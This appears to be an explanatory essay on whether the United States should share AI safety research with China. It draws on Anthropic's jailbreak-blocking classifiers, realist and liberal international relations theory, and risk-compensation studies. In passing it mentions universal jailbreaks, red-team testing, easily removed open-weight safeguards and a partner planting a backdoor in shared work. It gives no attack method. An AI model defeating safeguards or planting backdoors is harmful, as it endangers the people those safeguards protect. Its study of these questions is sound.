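# Relative-Gains Objections to Sharing AI Safety Research with a Strategic Rival

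## The objection in outline, and what sharing safety research means

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause accidents, be misused or act against their operators' intent. According to the relative-gains objection, a state that leads in this research can end up worse off by sharing it with a rival, even when both benefit, because the rival may benefit more and may turn the difference into speed, wealth or military power. The name comes from the study of international relations, where an absolute gain is what a state gets from a deal, whatever others get, and a relative gain is what it gets compared with its partner. Most of the current debate concerns the United States and China.

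A US laboratory may have a method that makes a model's safeguards (the measures in or around it that stop harmful use) harder to defeat, and must decide whether to share it with Chinese developers. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has developed something similar called "constitutional classifiers", separate models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work across many harmful requests. An earlier version let through one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, that version also required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor in which classifiers that need little computation screen all traffic and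 pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. It reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier and has a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give.

Chinese developers who adopted such a method would make their models harder to use in attacks on hospitals and power grids, including American ones. They would also benefit from those 1,700 hours of work without paying for them, and would have a cheaper and more reliable product to offer banks and ministries. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi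 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That danger is also a reason to want Chinese models better guarded.

A strategic rival is a state whose gains in power one's own government sees as a threat. The United States and China see each other this way. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and the call in China's latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The leader is the state whose best AI systems are more capable, and the laggard is the other. Bessent ranks the two countries first and second. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, uses the term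 for highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that such models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and warns that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. A classifier that runs on a developer's own servers doesn't protect a copy of the model running on someone else's machine, so the benefit of sharing the method with Chinese developers depends on whether they keep their weights private.

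### What counts as safety research

Bengio and colleagues, more than 100 contributors including staff of American and Chinese companies, limit the field to technical work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and leave out policy research. Their use of "merely" allows for work that does both, which is common.

Four kinds of research come up most often in the argument about sharing. Alignment training changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards higher-rated ones. Interpretability studies what goes on inside a model. One simple tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that can detect from the model's internal activity that, say, a request concerns weapons. Anthropic's newer system uses such probes.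 Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Safeguards research covers refusal training, filters and monitoring, including the classifiers in the opening example.

Sharing any of these kinds of research could help a rival with more than safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Human feedback can teach a model Communist Party ideology as readily as respect for freedom. A developer can use a test of hacking skill to train a model as well as to evaluate it. A few interpretability discoveries have led to model designs that are more efficient but no safer, and these are especially useful to firms short of computing power, such as Chinese firms under US export controls. RAND's examples show that safety research can have these other uses, but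 they give little indication of how much a rival would gain, which probably varies a great deal from one result to the next.

### Four ways of sharing

Open publication makes a method available to everyone. Anthropic openly published a paper on its classifiers, which a developer in Hangzhou can read as easily as one in San Francisco.

No laboratory has a reliable way to publish to the whole world except China. A website can block visitors by country, but one reader elsewhere can pass on a copy. Chinese scientists also belong to the research community that a ban would try to close to them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count co-authors on AI safety papers and find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner and has remained so, although most of the work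 still comes from Americans without foreign co-authors. For much research, then, the laboratory must choose between publishing to everyone and publishing to no one. It can soften the choice by describing an idea but holding back the code and training data, which slows a rival but doesn't stop it. If it publishes nothing, it also withholds the method from other American developers, allied governments and academics who might have found its flaws. Anyone who raises the objection against publication has to count those losses too.

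In a transfer to one recipient, a government or company gives the method to a named party and nobody else. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to the simplicity of the early locks, which American experts could describe without revealing anything about the weapons. Relative gains are easiest to see in this form of sharing, because no third party benefits directly and the comparison involves only two states.

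In joint work, people from both sides pursue a result together. Bucknall and colleagues call this collaboration and cite the joint testing exercises of the American and British AI safety institutes as an example. Between rivals, it can range from a co-authored paper to the project Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, in which the two governments would jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Joint work carries a risk that a published paper does not, because a partner with access to shared systems could install a backdoor.

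The mildest form of sharing is an exchange of practices without technical detail. RAND lists risk management frameworks, "red lines" for alarming model behaviour, and lessons from running a safety institute. The United States could learn from China too. When RAND published the piece in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing. The official dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in 2026 looks closest to this form. Ahead of its November session, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. War on the Rocks judges that such dialogues and incident channels would not change the underlying balance of AI power.

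Practices and techniques can be hard to separate. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) wants the two countries to share approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens. He concedes that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he suggests, officials can discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

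### The four premises

The objection needs four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. The rival gains more from the research than the sharer does.
2. The rival turns its gain into faster deployment, or into economic or military power.
3. That added power endangers the sharer.
4. The danger outweighs what the sharer gains from having a safer rival.

The rival plausibly gains more whenever the sharer is ahead. The sharer already has the method, so it benefits mainly from fewer accidents and attacks reaching it from abroad. The rival gets the method, saves the effort of developing it, and has fewer accidents at home. RAND thought in early 2025 that the United States "quite clearly" led China in technical safety. Sheehan, writing in July 2026, agrees that frontier safety is a newer field in China, but he says the American lead is far from guaranteed and thinks breakthroughs may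 come from Chinese researchers. Beijing would then be the side worried about giving too much away by sharing them.

In RAND's metaphor, sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organizations to drive faster and more dangerously. A government would more readily use AI in sensitive civilian and military roles if it were more robust and controllable. Some of the best support for this comes from people who favour sharing. Bengio and colleagues write that doubts about reliability and security are leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), so progress on them enables innovation as much as it prevents harm. They mean this as encouragement to fund the research, but an American official could read it as a warning, because whatever removes the bottleneck for everyone removes it for China. Bengio and colleagues also hold that sharing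 much of what researchers learn serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". This is hard to reconcile with their first statement for agent reliability, but easier for the areas they single out as being of mutual interest, including risk-management standards and certain ways of verifying claims about AI systems.

The objection applies only to rivals because it claims that the other country's added power endangers the sharer. Britain may well have gained more than the United States from their joint testing, but that gave Washington no cause for concern. RAND names three dangers in the Chinese case. China could become a more formidable competitor, it could put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military use, where they might set off a crisis, or it could suffer catastrophic accidents that spill over its borders. Only the first danger is strictly a matter of relative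 gains, since a crisis or a catastrophe would also hurt China, and the United States would want to avoid either one even if it didn't care about its rank. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much states care about rank.

Weighing the safety gains against the capability gains is the hardest part to settle. Sheehan offers an example: if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and he proposes no way of measuring either, though he thinks closely monitoring the balance would be critical to any talks. Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperating in each research area. They judge that rivals can more easily cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations, where a partner might learn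 techniques for getting the best performance from a model. They leave the specific benefits for later work, so their ranking covers only the risks. It does suggest that a single verdict on "safety research" will be wrong for part of it.

All four claims depend on the assumption that withholding works. RAND acknowledges that it may only delay China's researchers, who are skilled and will probably find most of the same methods eventually. It responds that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. That response has some force for a method that Chinese laboratories are far from finding, but much less for one they would soon find anyway, and an outsider will often be unable to tell which kind a given method is.

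### What sharing reveals, and why a rival may refuse

Sharing safety research can also show how advanced the sharer is, which would be a worry even if the rival could build nothing with what it received. A laboratory that offers a detailed test for some dangerous skill hints that it has models for which the test is worth running. A study of how AI might attack a country's networks can, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, require close knowledge of those networks. The problem grows with the complexity of what is shared. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* draws on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

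Information of this kind benefits whoever receives it, and some Americans recommend the talks for that reason. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials believe AI safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, an argument that officials in Beijing can also read.

China also has grounds to object to accepting help. A safety method from an American laboratory might contain a hidden flaw. Asking for it would show where Chinese developers are weak, and adopting it might use up their computing power and lose them customers while the United States enjoyed the protection and kept its lead. In the Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that Trump has the leeway to approve the talks because he is confident of being ahead, which would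 not reassure the side that is behind. Sheehan warns against letting the dialogue become a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for looser American controls on chips. Beijing would make that offer only if it saw safety work at least partly as a favour to Washington, and a government with that view will look for the drawbacks of adopting an American method, even a free one.

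## Relative and absolute gains in international relations theory

Realists, whose school of international relations is the one most closely tied to the idea of relative gains, start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no government stands above states. Unlike a firm cheated by a supplier, which can go to court, a state under attack must rely on its own strength and any allies that come to its aid. Realists infer that states put security first and often decline to cooperate even where they have common interests.

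Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when two insecure states could both profit from a deal, they must ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both will gain. If they divide a gain two to one, for example, the state with the larger share could spend the extra on a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. Even large gains for both therefore won't lead them to cooperate while each fears how the other would use its new strength. States ask who will gain more out of fear rather than envy, and a state that felt safe would have no reason to ask.

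### Keohane's case for cooperation

Earlier liberals had argued that international organizations, multinational companies and the welfare state were making security matter less. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane gave up most of this argument. He accepted that states are the main actors, that they are rational and self-interested, and that nobody governs them, but he set out to show that realist pessimism does not follow from these assumptions.

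Robert Keohane thought the main obstacle to cooperation was the fear of being cheated, which the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of one. States that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to cooperate, and Keohane argued that international institutions strengthen that reason. An institution can show each government what the others are doing, make agreements easier to reach and increase the harm a government does to itself by breaking a promise.

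Keohane assumes that states are strictly egoistic, meaning that each cares about its own gains and is indifferent to those of others. He was writing mainly about economic relations among rich market economies, most of them American allies, where this assumption was more plausible than it would have been for the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that Keohane and his colleagues had misread anarchy as only the lack of anyone to enforce promises. For realists, it also means that there is no one to stop one state from conquering another. A state may therefore refuse a deal even if it expects its partner to comply fully, because the deal would make the partner stronger. Better enforcement deals with cheating, but institutions can do little about this second concern.

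Grieco put the difference into a formula. Let V be a state's own gain from a deal and W its partner's. The value the state places on the deal is

U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. For Keohane's egoist, k is zero and U is simply V. Grieco holds that k varies but always exceeds zero.

If a deal gives a state 2 and its partner 3, the gap is 1 and the deal is worth 2 − k to the state. An egoist values it at 2, a state with a k of ½ values it at 1.5, and a state with a k above 2 refuses it, even though the deal would leave it better off than no deal. In general, a state refuses when k exceeds V/(W − V), its own gain divided by the gap. If the partner gained only 2.2, the state would refuse only if k exceeded 10. If the partner gained 6, it would refuse if k exceeded ½. A government can therefore be quite sensitive to gaps and still accept many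 unequal deals, if its own gain is large relative to the gap.

Everything then depends on k. Grieco attaches no numbers to it but says what raises it:

- The partner is a long-standing adversary and not a long-standing ally.
- The deal concerns security more than prosperity.
- The state's relative power has been falling.
- The gains turn easily into capabilities in the field the deal covers.
- Those capabilities, or the influence they bring, carry over easily into other fields.

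The first two factors make k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, high for the United States and China on AI. Other things being equal, the third should make k lower for China, which has been catching up, than for the United States, which fears being caught. The last two depend on how convertible a gain is, which varies from one safety method to the next.

According to Grieco, states worry less when a larger gain goes to a fellow member of a security community, a group whose members no longer expect war with one another, than when it goes to an antagonist. They still worry, because "today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy in war", a line that Engelsberg Ideas' *Regime change and the breaking of alliances* quotes in discussing the Trump administration's downgrading of Europe.

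Grieco tested the idea on allies in his 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, which examines the rules on non-tariff trade barriers that the United States and the European Community negotiated in the 1970s. He attributed the poor record of some of the rules largely to European worries about American gains. The case is a hard test because realists expect such worries to be weakest among allies. But the evidence is ambiguous, since a European government that feared for its own suppliers would have resisted the same rules even if it did not care whether the United States gained more. Most evidence about relative gains has this ambiguity, including what officials now say about AI.

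Compensation can sometimes repair a deal that fails on these grounds. In Grieco's account, states seek a division of gains that roughly preserves the balance of power from before the deal, and they trade concessions for compensation to reach it. In the example, a side payment of ½ from the partner would leave each side with 2.5, and with no gap the state would accept at any value of k. In return for a safety method, China might share something Washington lacks, such as its experience with mandatory incident reporting, but the two sides would find it difficult to agree on what either is worth.

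### Fear of falling behind and the wish to pull ahead

Grieco calls his states defensive, meaning that they want to keep others from gaining on them but don't necessarily want the widest possible lead. His formula doesn't draw this distinction. If a state gains 3 and its partner gains 2, the gap is negative and the deal is worth 3 + k, so the state values gaining more than its partner as much as it dislikes gaining less by the same amount. To describe a purely defensive state, the formula would have to count the gap only when the partner gains more.

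The two kinds of state choose differently. Suppose that k is 1 and a government can choose between a deal that gives it 4 and its partner 5, and one that gives it 2 and its partner nothing. Both kinds of state value the first deal at 3. A defensive state values the second at 2, so it takes the first. A state that wants to widen gaps values the second at 4, so it takes that one, giving up half of its own gain to leave its partner with nothing. If American officials want to widen the gap as well as be secure, showing them that sharing would leave the United States secure won't persuade them.

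Realists disagree about how much power states normally seek. Mearsheimer holds that great powers seek as much as they can get. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he reads Waltz as assuming only that states are the key actors under anarchy and want to survive, and as deducing that they will try to be "somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals". A leading state may already have that margin.

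Grieco's formula compares the gains each state makes from a deal, but fear of falling behind is usually about total capability. If a leader with 20 units of capability gains 2 while a laggard with 10 gains 3, the leader's margin shrinks only from 10 to 9. The formula counts this against the leader as heavily as if the two had started level. A defensive leader concerned with totals would tolerate some catching up until its margin became thin. The American debate over sharing is partly about how large that margin is.

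Grieco also identified predictions on which the two schools differ, and three bear on any agreement over AI safety. Keohane's liberal school expects long-lasting agreements to do better, because each side has more to lose by cheating. Grieco thinks the size of the gap in gains matters more, and that a state that fears the gap may prefer an agreement it can leave. Liberals favour few partners because negotiating and monitoring are simpler, whereas realists see an advantage in many because unequal gains are more likely to even out. Liberals expect cooperation to succeed where a deal brings benefits in several fields at once, such as an industrial gain that also helps the armed forces, while realists expect such deals to fail for the same reason. The realist prediction on this last point fits the talks between Washington and Beijing better so far, since both governments have exchanged practices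 and avoided techniques with commercial and military uses.

### Two states and many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, grants that states may care about rank and works out what would follow. He finds that realists are right about two states in a prisoner's dilemma, but that their argument weakens quickly outside that case.

Grieco's formula can show how concern for relative gains increases the temptation to cheat. Suppose two governments in a prisoner's dilemma each decide whether to share a result. Each gets 3 if both share and 2 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, so taking without giving beats mutual sharing by 1. If both governments have a k of ½, the cheater's payoff rises from 4 to 5.5, because half of its 3-point lead is added. Mutual sharing is still worth 3, so the temptation grows from 1 to 2.5.

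The result differs if each government gets 4 when both share, 3 when it takes without giving, 2 when neither shares, and 1 when it gives and gets nothing. A government that expects the other to share then does best by sharing too. Concern for gaps raises the value of cheating to 3 + 2k, which exceeds 4 only when k is above ½. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal argues more generally that concern for relative gains gives realists a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, but that it matters much less if the underlying situation wasn't one already. Whether sharing safety research is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how much a safer rival is worth to the sharer. If American hospitals suffer fewer attacks because a Chinese model has better safeguards, the second set of payoffs may be closer to the truth.

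Snidal's better-known result is that when many states compete, a state that gains less than its partner from a deal still gains on every state outside it. Grieco's formula can be extended to show this by having a state weigh its average gap with all the others, which is simpler than Snidal's own model but works in the same direction. The deal still gives the state 2 and its partner 3, and a third state gets nothing. The state gains 1 less than its partner and 2 more than the third state, so on average it is ½ ahead. The deal is then worth 2 + k/2, and concern for relative gains becomes a reason to sign. A defensive state, which places no value on gaining more than the third state, would value the deal at 2 − k/2 and refuse only if k exceeded 4, twice the threshold with two states. With ten states the threshold would be 18.

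In a world of many states, a government that refuses a deal can also fall behind all the others that make deals of their own.

These results depend on the assumption that the state cares equally about every other state. If it instead puts nine-tenths of its concern on its partner and one-tenth on the bystander, the deal is worth 2 − 0.7k, and the state refuses once k exceeds about 2.9, not much above the two-state threshold of 2. The benefit of having more states almost disappears when a government focuses nearly all its concern on its partner, as Washington may with China.

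It also disappears, for a different reason, when the sharer publishes. In Snidal's model, bystanders lose ground because they are outside the deal, but published research is available to everyone. If an American laboratory posts a method online and every other country gains 3 from it while the United States gains 2, the average gap is 1 however many countries there are, and publication is worth 2 − k to the United States, as in the two-state case. American officials may not mind if Canada gains, which would shrink the gap, but that reduction depends on how many states are friendly, not on how many there are. Snidal's argument is strongest for a transfer to one recipient.

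### Is AI a two-state contest?

Competition over the most capable models is close to a two-state race. No one in the current American debate seems to worry much about who is third. Snidal thinks relative gains may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are central, so his result offers Washington and Beijing little reassurance about frontier capability.

More countries seem to play a role in AI away from the frontier. Britain has a well-established AI safety institute, and Bengio and colleagues' work had contributors from many countries. Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to making the advanced chips everyone depends on. Any of several countries can release an open-weight model that reaches users everywhere. A safety method that Washington withholds may therefore reach Chinese developers from London, Singapore or Montreal.

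Middle-ranking states face a different calculation from the American one. Britain can't expect to lead China in frontier AI, so it loses little if China gains more from a shared method, and it may gain ground on its other competitors by being the country that Chinese researchers work with. If several such states reason this way, the United States gets less protection from withholding research and loses some influence over how that research develops. The relative-gains objection could still hold for methods that only the United States and China can discover, and those are probably the ones American officials most want to protect.

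### Powell and the threat of force

Grieco and Keohane disagree about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes the difference to the circumstances states face. The states in his model care only about their own payoffs, as Keohane's do, but they sometimes behave as Grieco expects because a partner could use its gains from cooperation against them in a later war.

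An example much simpler than Powell's model shows how this happens. Two states can sign the deal that gives one of them 2 and the other 3. Each also has a future worth 10, and after the deal either can attack to try to take the other's future as well. If their gains were equal, each would have an even chance of winning a war. Suppose that the extra unit raises the partner's chance to 60 percent, and that war costs each side 1. By attacking, the partner can expect 60 percent of 20, minus 1, which is 11. It would have only 10 in peace, so it attacks. The first state can then expect 40 percent of 20, minus 1, which is 7. Adding its gain of 2 from the deal gives 9, and without the deal it would have had 10. It therefore refuses the deal, even though it places no value on rank.

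If the cost of war rises to 3, the partner's expected return from attacking falls to 9, so it stays at peace. The first state then keeps its 10 and its gain of 2, and accepts the same unequal deal. Preferences and the gap in gains are unchanged. The first state accepts because the threat is gone. It also accepts if the cost is 1 but the extra unit doesn't affect the odds of winning, because an even fight at that cost isn't worth starting.

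The first state can lose even without a war. In the case where war does little damage, the partner could threaten to attack, and the two could settle on a transfer of between 1 and 3 units from the first state. That would take at least half of the first state's gain and possibly more than all of it. A government may therefore have good reason to fear a gap even if it never expects a war over it.

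On this account, k results from the conditions states face. It rises when a present gain can help win a future war and fighting would bring small losses, and it falls towards zero when the losses would exceed anything a state could hope to take. This should be fairly reassuring to American and Chinese officials, since both countries have nuclear weapons and a war between them could destroy far more than either would win. Yet both governments talk about leading in AI as though rank mattered a great deal. They may fear coercion short of war, over Taiwan or trade, where a stronger state can press harder. Or they may suspect that AI could reduce the losses of war for whoever is ahead, for instance by making the other side's forces easier to find or disable. In that case, nuclear weapons would be least dependable as a source of reassurance when the lead was largest. Powell's approach can accommodate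 either possibility, but someone has to show which safety methods would help a state coerce its rival or reduce its own losses in war.

### The exchange of 1993

Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, and he said the proof did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

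Snidal appears to have the stronger mathematical argument. He and Grieco disagreed less about the effect of the number of states than the tone of their exchange suggests, since Grieco had already written in 1988 that having more partners makes an agreement easier. But a realist can accept Snidal's proof and still hold that only one rival matters. Whether that is true depends on the particular state and time, so a more general proof won't settle it.

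Grieco was less critical of Powell's model, which he called constructive, but he complained that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. His complaint is plausible for a state that cares about more than invasion. A partner that has pulled ahead in a new technology can set technical standards, attract the best researchers and make others depend on its products, all without threatening force. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints. But if more sources are added, any refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of concern about relative gains, unless the person making the claim says beforehand which source is at work and what would be different without it.

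### Whether the debate was about anything

Some scholars came to think that the debate had little substance. Powell's *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994) reviewed two collections of essays from it. According to the political scientist Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), Powell argued that both camps mistook effects for causes. In Powell's view, whether a state attends to relative gains depends on its security environment, including how easily an attacker can overcome a defender. Scholars therefore need to explain a state's concern with relative gains rather than assume it.

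Miller illustrates this with economics. Firms behave differently under perfect competition than under monopoly, but economists assume that all firms want profit and attribute the difference to the market. In his telling, realists and liberals did the opposite. They gave states different preferences, put them into the same basic prisoner's dilemma, and then argued over which preferences were right. No observation could settle that argument, because it was about an assumption.

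He also objects to using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because repetition shows the value of cooperation only if both players survive to the next round, and a player that could eliminate the other would end the game. Liberals have no answer to this objection within their simplest model, and realists don't explain when an absolute gain would become a dangerous relative one. Niou and Ordeshook had already reached a similar conclusion in *'Less Filling, Tastes Great'*. They treat the goals that theorists attribute to states as by-products of other things, and a choice between theories as a redescription of the strategic environment.

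R. Harrison Wagner, whose 2007 book Miller also draws on, goes further, arguing that all gains from bargaining are relative because states bargain over things they can divide, such as territory or access to a market, and a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. Goodwill may have followed, but India still got less than it wanted.

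Wagner's point fits borders better than safety research, because two countries can use the same safety method but can't both hold the same territory. They may still have to divide what the method helps them win, such as customers, military advantage or influence over third countries. A dispute about sharing safety research therefore involves both goods that countries can share and goods they may have to divide, so the claim that all gains are relative and the claim that none are each describe only part of it.

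The critics are right that the general question of whether states seek absolute or relative gains has no useful answer. Their criticism is weaker against the narrower claim that a particular state should refuse a particular deal because its rival would use the difference in gains in a specified way. The formula is still a convenient way to record how sensitive a government is to relative gains, as long as nobody treats k as an explanation.

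### What each author would ask about AI safety research

Suppose U.S. officials are considering whether an American laboratory should give Chinese developers a method for making AI agents more reliable. Waltz would ask what China could do with the difference if it gained more. He would probably accept a general answer, such as that China would be stronger, because he thinks it is too dangerous for insecure states to wait for a precise one.

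Keohane would be more interested in what the two governments could learn about each other. An official who fears that China will promise not to use the method in weapons and then do so anyway is worried about cheating, and an institution that let each side see how the other used shared research might help. The official dialogue due in November is a small step in that direction. But Keohane would have to explain why arguments he developed for trade and finance among friendly economies should hold between rivals, and why Beijing would let anyone inspect the uses that matter most to it.

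For Grieco, even perfect inspection would not solve the problem, because China could keep every promise and still gain more. He would ask how large the difference was compared with America's own gain, and whether China could offer something to close it. He would also expect the talks to go better if officials kept chips and trade out of them. Snidal would ask who else could supply the method. If a British laboratory was likely to publish something similar within the year, officials would learn little about the effect of refusing to share by comparing American and Chinese gains.

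Powell would ask whether the method could change who would win a war between the two countries or what the war would cost, and how far either side could use that prospect to extract concessions. A filter that stops a commercial chatbot from helping with cyberattacks is unlikely to change either the outcome or the cost, but a technique that keeps a drone swarm working reliably under attack might. Powell's argument therefore gives Washington a reason to withhold the drone technique that doesn't apply to the filter, although both count as safety research.

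## Does cheaper safety make a rival deploy faster?

RAND's seatbelts-and-brakes argument could count against sharing even the chatbot filter, because the argument requires only that Chinese organizations use AI more once it is safer. American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan coded locks for its nuclear weapons. RAND thinks even talks on topics such as risk management could have some of the same effect, although they would keep the most sensitive technical details private.

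People often confuse the worry that wider use of AI would make China stronger with the worry that the extra use would cause more accidents than the method prevents. The second worry depends on how much more AI Chinese organizations would deploy, and RAND doesn't estimate that. Economists have debated a similar question since the 1970s, mostly using evidence from cars.

### Safer cars

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each act less dangerous. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter in a road safety book, quotes a description from the late 1930s in which a driver with better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin, so the brakes alone don't make driving safer.

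Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, applied the idea to the American car safety rules of the 1960s. He argued that the rules had reduced the harm from an accident by more than the market would have, and that drivers responded by taking more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the result. By Robertson's account, Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. A pedestrian bears some of the danger of faster driving but is not protected by the driver's seat belt. Other countries would be partly in the pedestrian's position if a Chinese AI system's failure spread abroad.

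Later studies disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, judged it important but could not estimate it precisely. They expected requiring restraints while relaxing speed limits to reduce deaths only modestly. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most tests have found some compensation, but they used aggregate data, which cannot follow individual drivers. Peltzman, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, called his study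 "a primitive piece of work". He said his critics accept the theory and the debate is about the size of the effect in specific cases.

Professional racing may be a closer comparison than ordinary traffic, since racing drivers, like AI developers, lose something when a competitor gets ahead. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so compensation was complete. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, compensation was incomplete. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, who found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race increased. So even among professional racers, competition doesn't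 reliably cancel the benefit of a safety device.

### A method that halves the risk

Suppose a rival has 100 AI systems in use and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident, so it can expect one accident a year. A shared method halves the chance to 0.5 percent. If the rival keeps 100 systems, it can expect half an accident a year. If it expands to 150, it can expect 0.75, still fewer than before. If it doubles to 200, it is back to one accident a year, and at 300 it can expect 1.5, more than it had without the method.

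If a method cuts the risk of each deployment by a fraction c, deployments must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c) to cancel the benefit. Large improvements are therefore much harder to cancel than small ones. Deployments would have to rise by about 11 percent to offset a method that removes a tenth of the risk, and tenfold to offset one that removes nine-tenths.

The rival ends up with more AI in use whether it deploys 150, 200 or 300 systems. An American official who cares only about accidents should share the method if the rival would deploy 150 and refuse if it would deploy 300. One who cares only about Chinese strength has a reason to refuse in all three cases. Evidence that China would deploy 50% more systems would therefore support only the worry about strength, and it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that sharing makes the world more dangerous. It would also be a mistake to conclude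 that the objection has failed because accidents would fall.

Counting systems also leaves out where China would use AI, which concerns RAND as much as how often China would use it. If the rival expands to 150 systems and puts the new ones into air defence and power grids, so that the average accident does twice the harm, expected harm rises to 1.5 times its old level even though there are fewer accidents.

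How far deployments grow depends on what was holding them back. Suppose that using a system costs 12 units, of which 10 go on chips, staff and electricity and 2 are the accident losses the user expects. Halving the accident risk lowers the cost to 11, and accidents would rise only if the rival more than doubled its use in response to that 8 percent saving. If chips, staff and electricity cost 2 units and expected accidents cost 10, halving the risk lowers the cost from 12 to 7, and a doubling is quite plausible. Compensation should therefore be strongest where fear of failure is the main obstacle. That probably describes weapons systems better than chatbots, since a shortage of computing power may limit Chinese firms' chatbots first. Bengio and colleagues judge that doubts about reliability are a leading bottleneck for AI agents, which puts agent reliability among the riskier things to share.

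When deciding how much to deploy, an operator counts only the losses it would bear itself. A filter that stops a Chinese model from helping criminals attack American hospitals prevents very little loss to the model's Chinese operator, so it gives the operator little reason to deploy more. Methods that mainly protect foreigners are therefore the least likely to cause risk compensation, but a rival also has the least reason to adopt them.

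### The safety tax

The safety tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model in which it determines how developers respond to cheaper inputs. Two or more players compete to develop a new AI system. Each buys computing power at a price r and divides it between safety (Xs) and performance (Xp). Safety s and performance p then follow from

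p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

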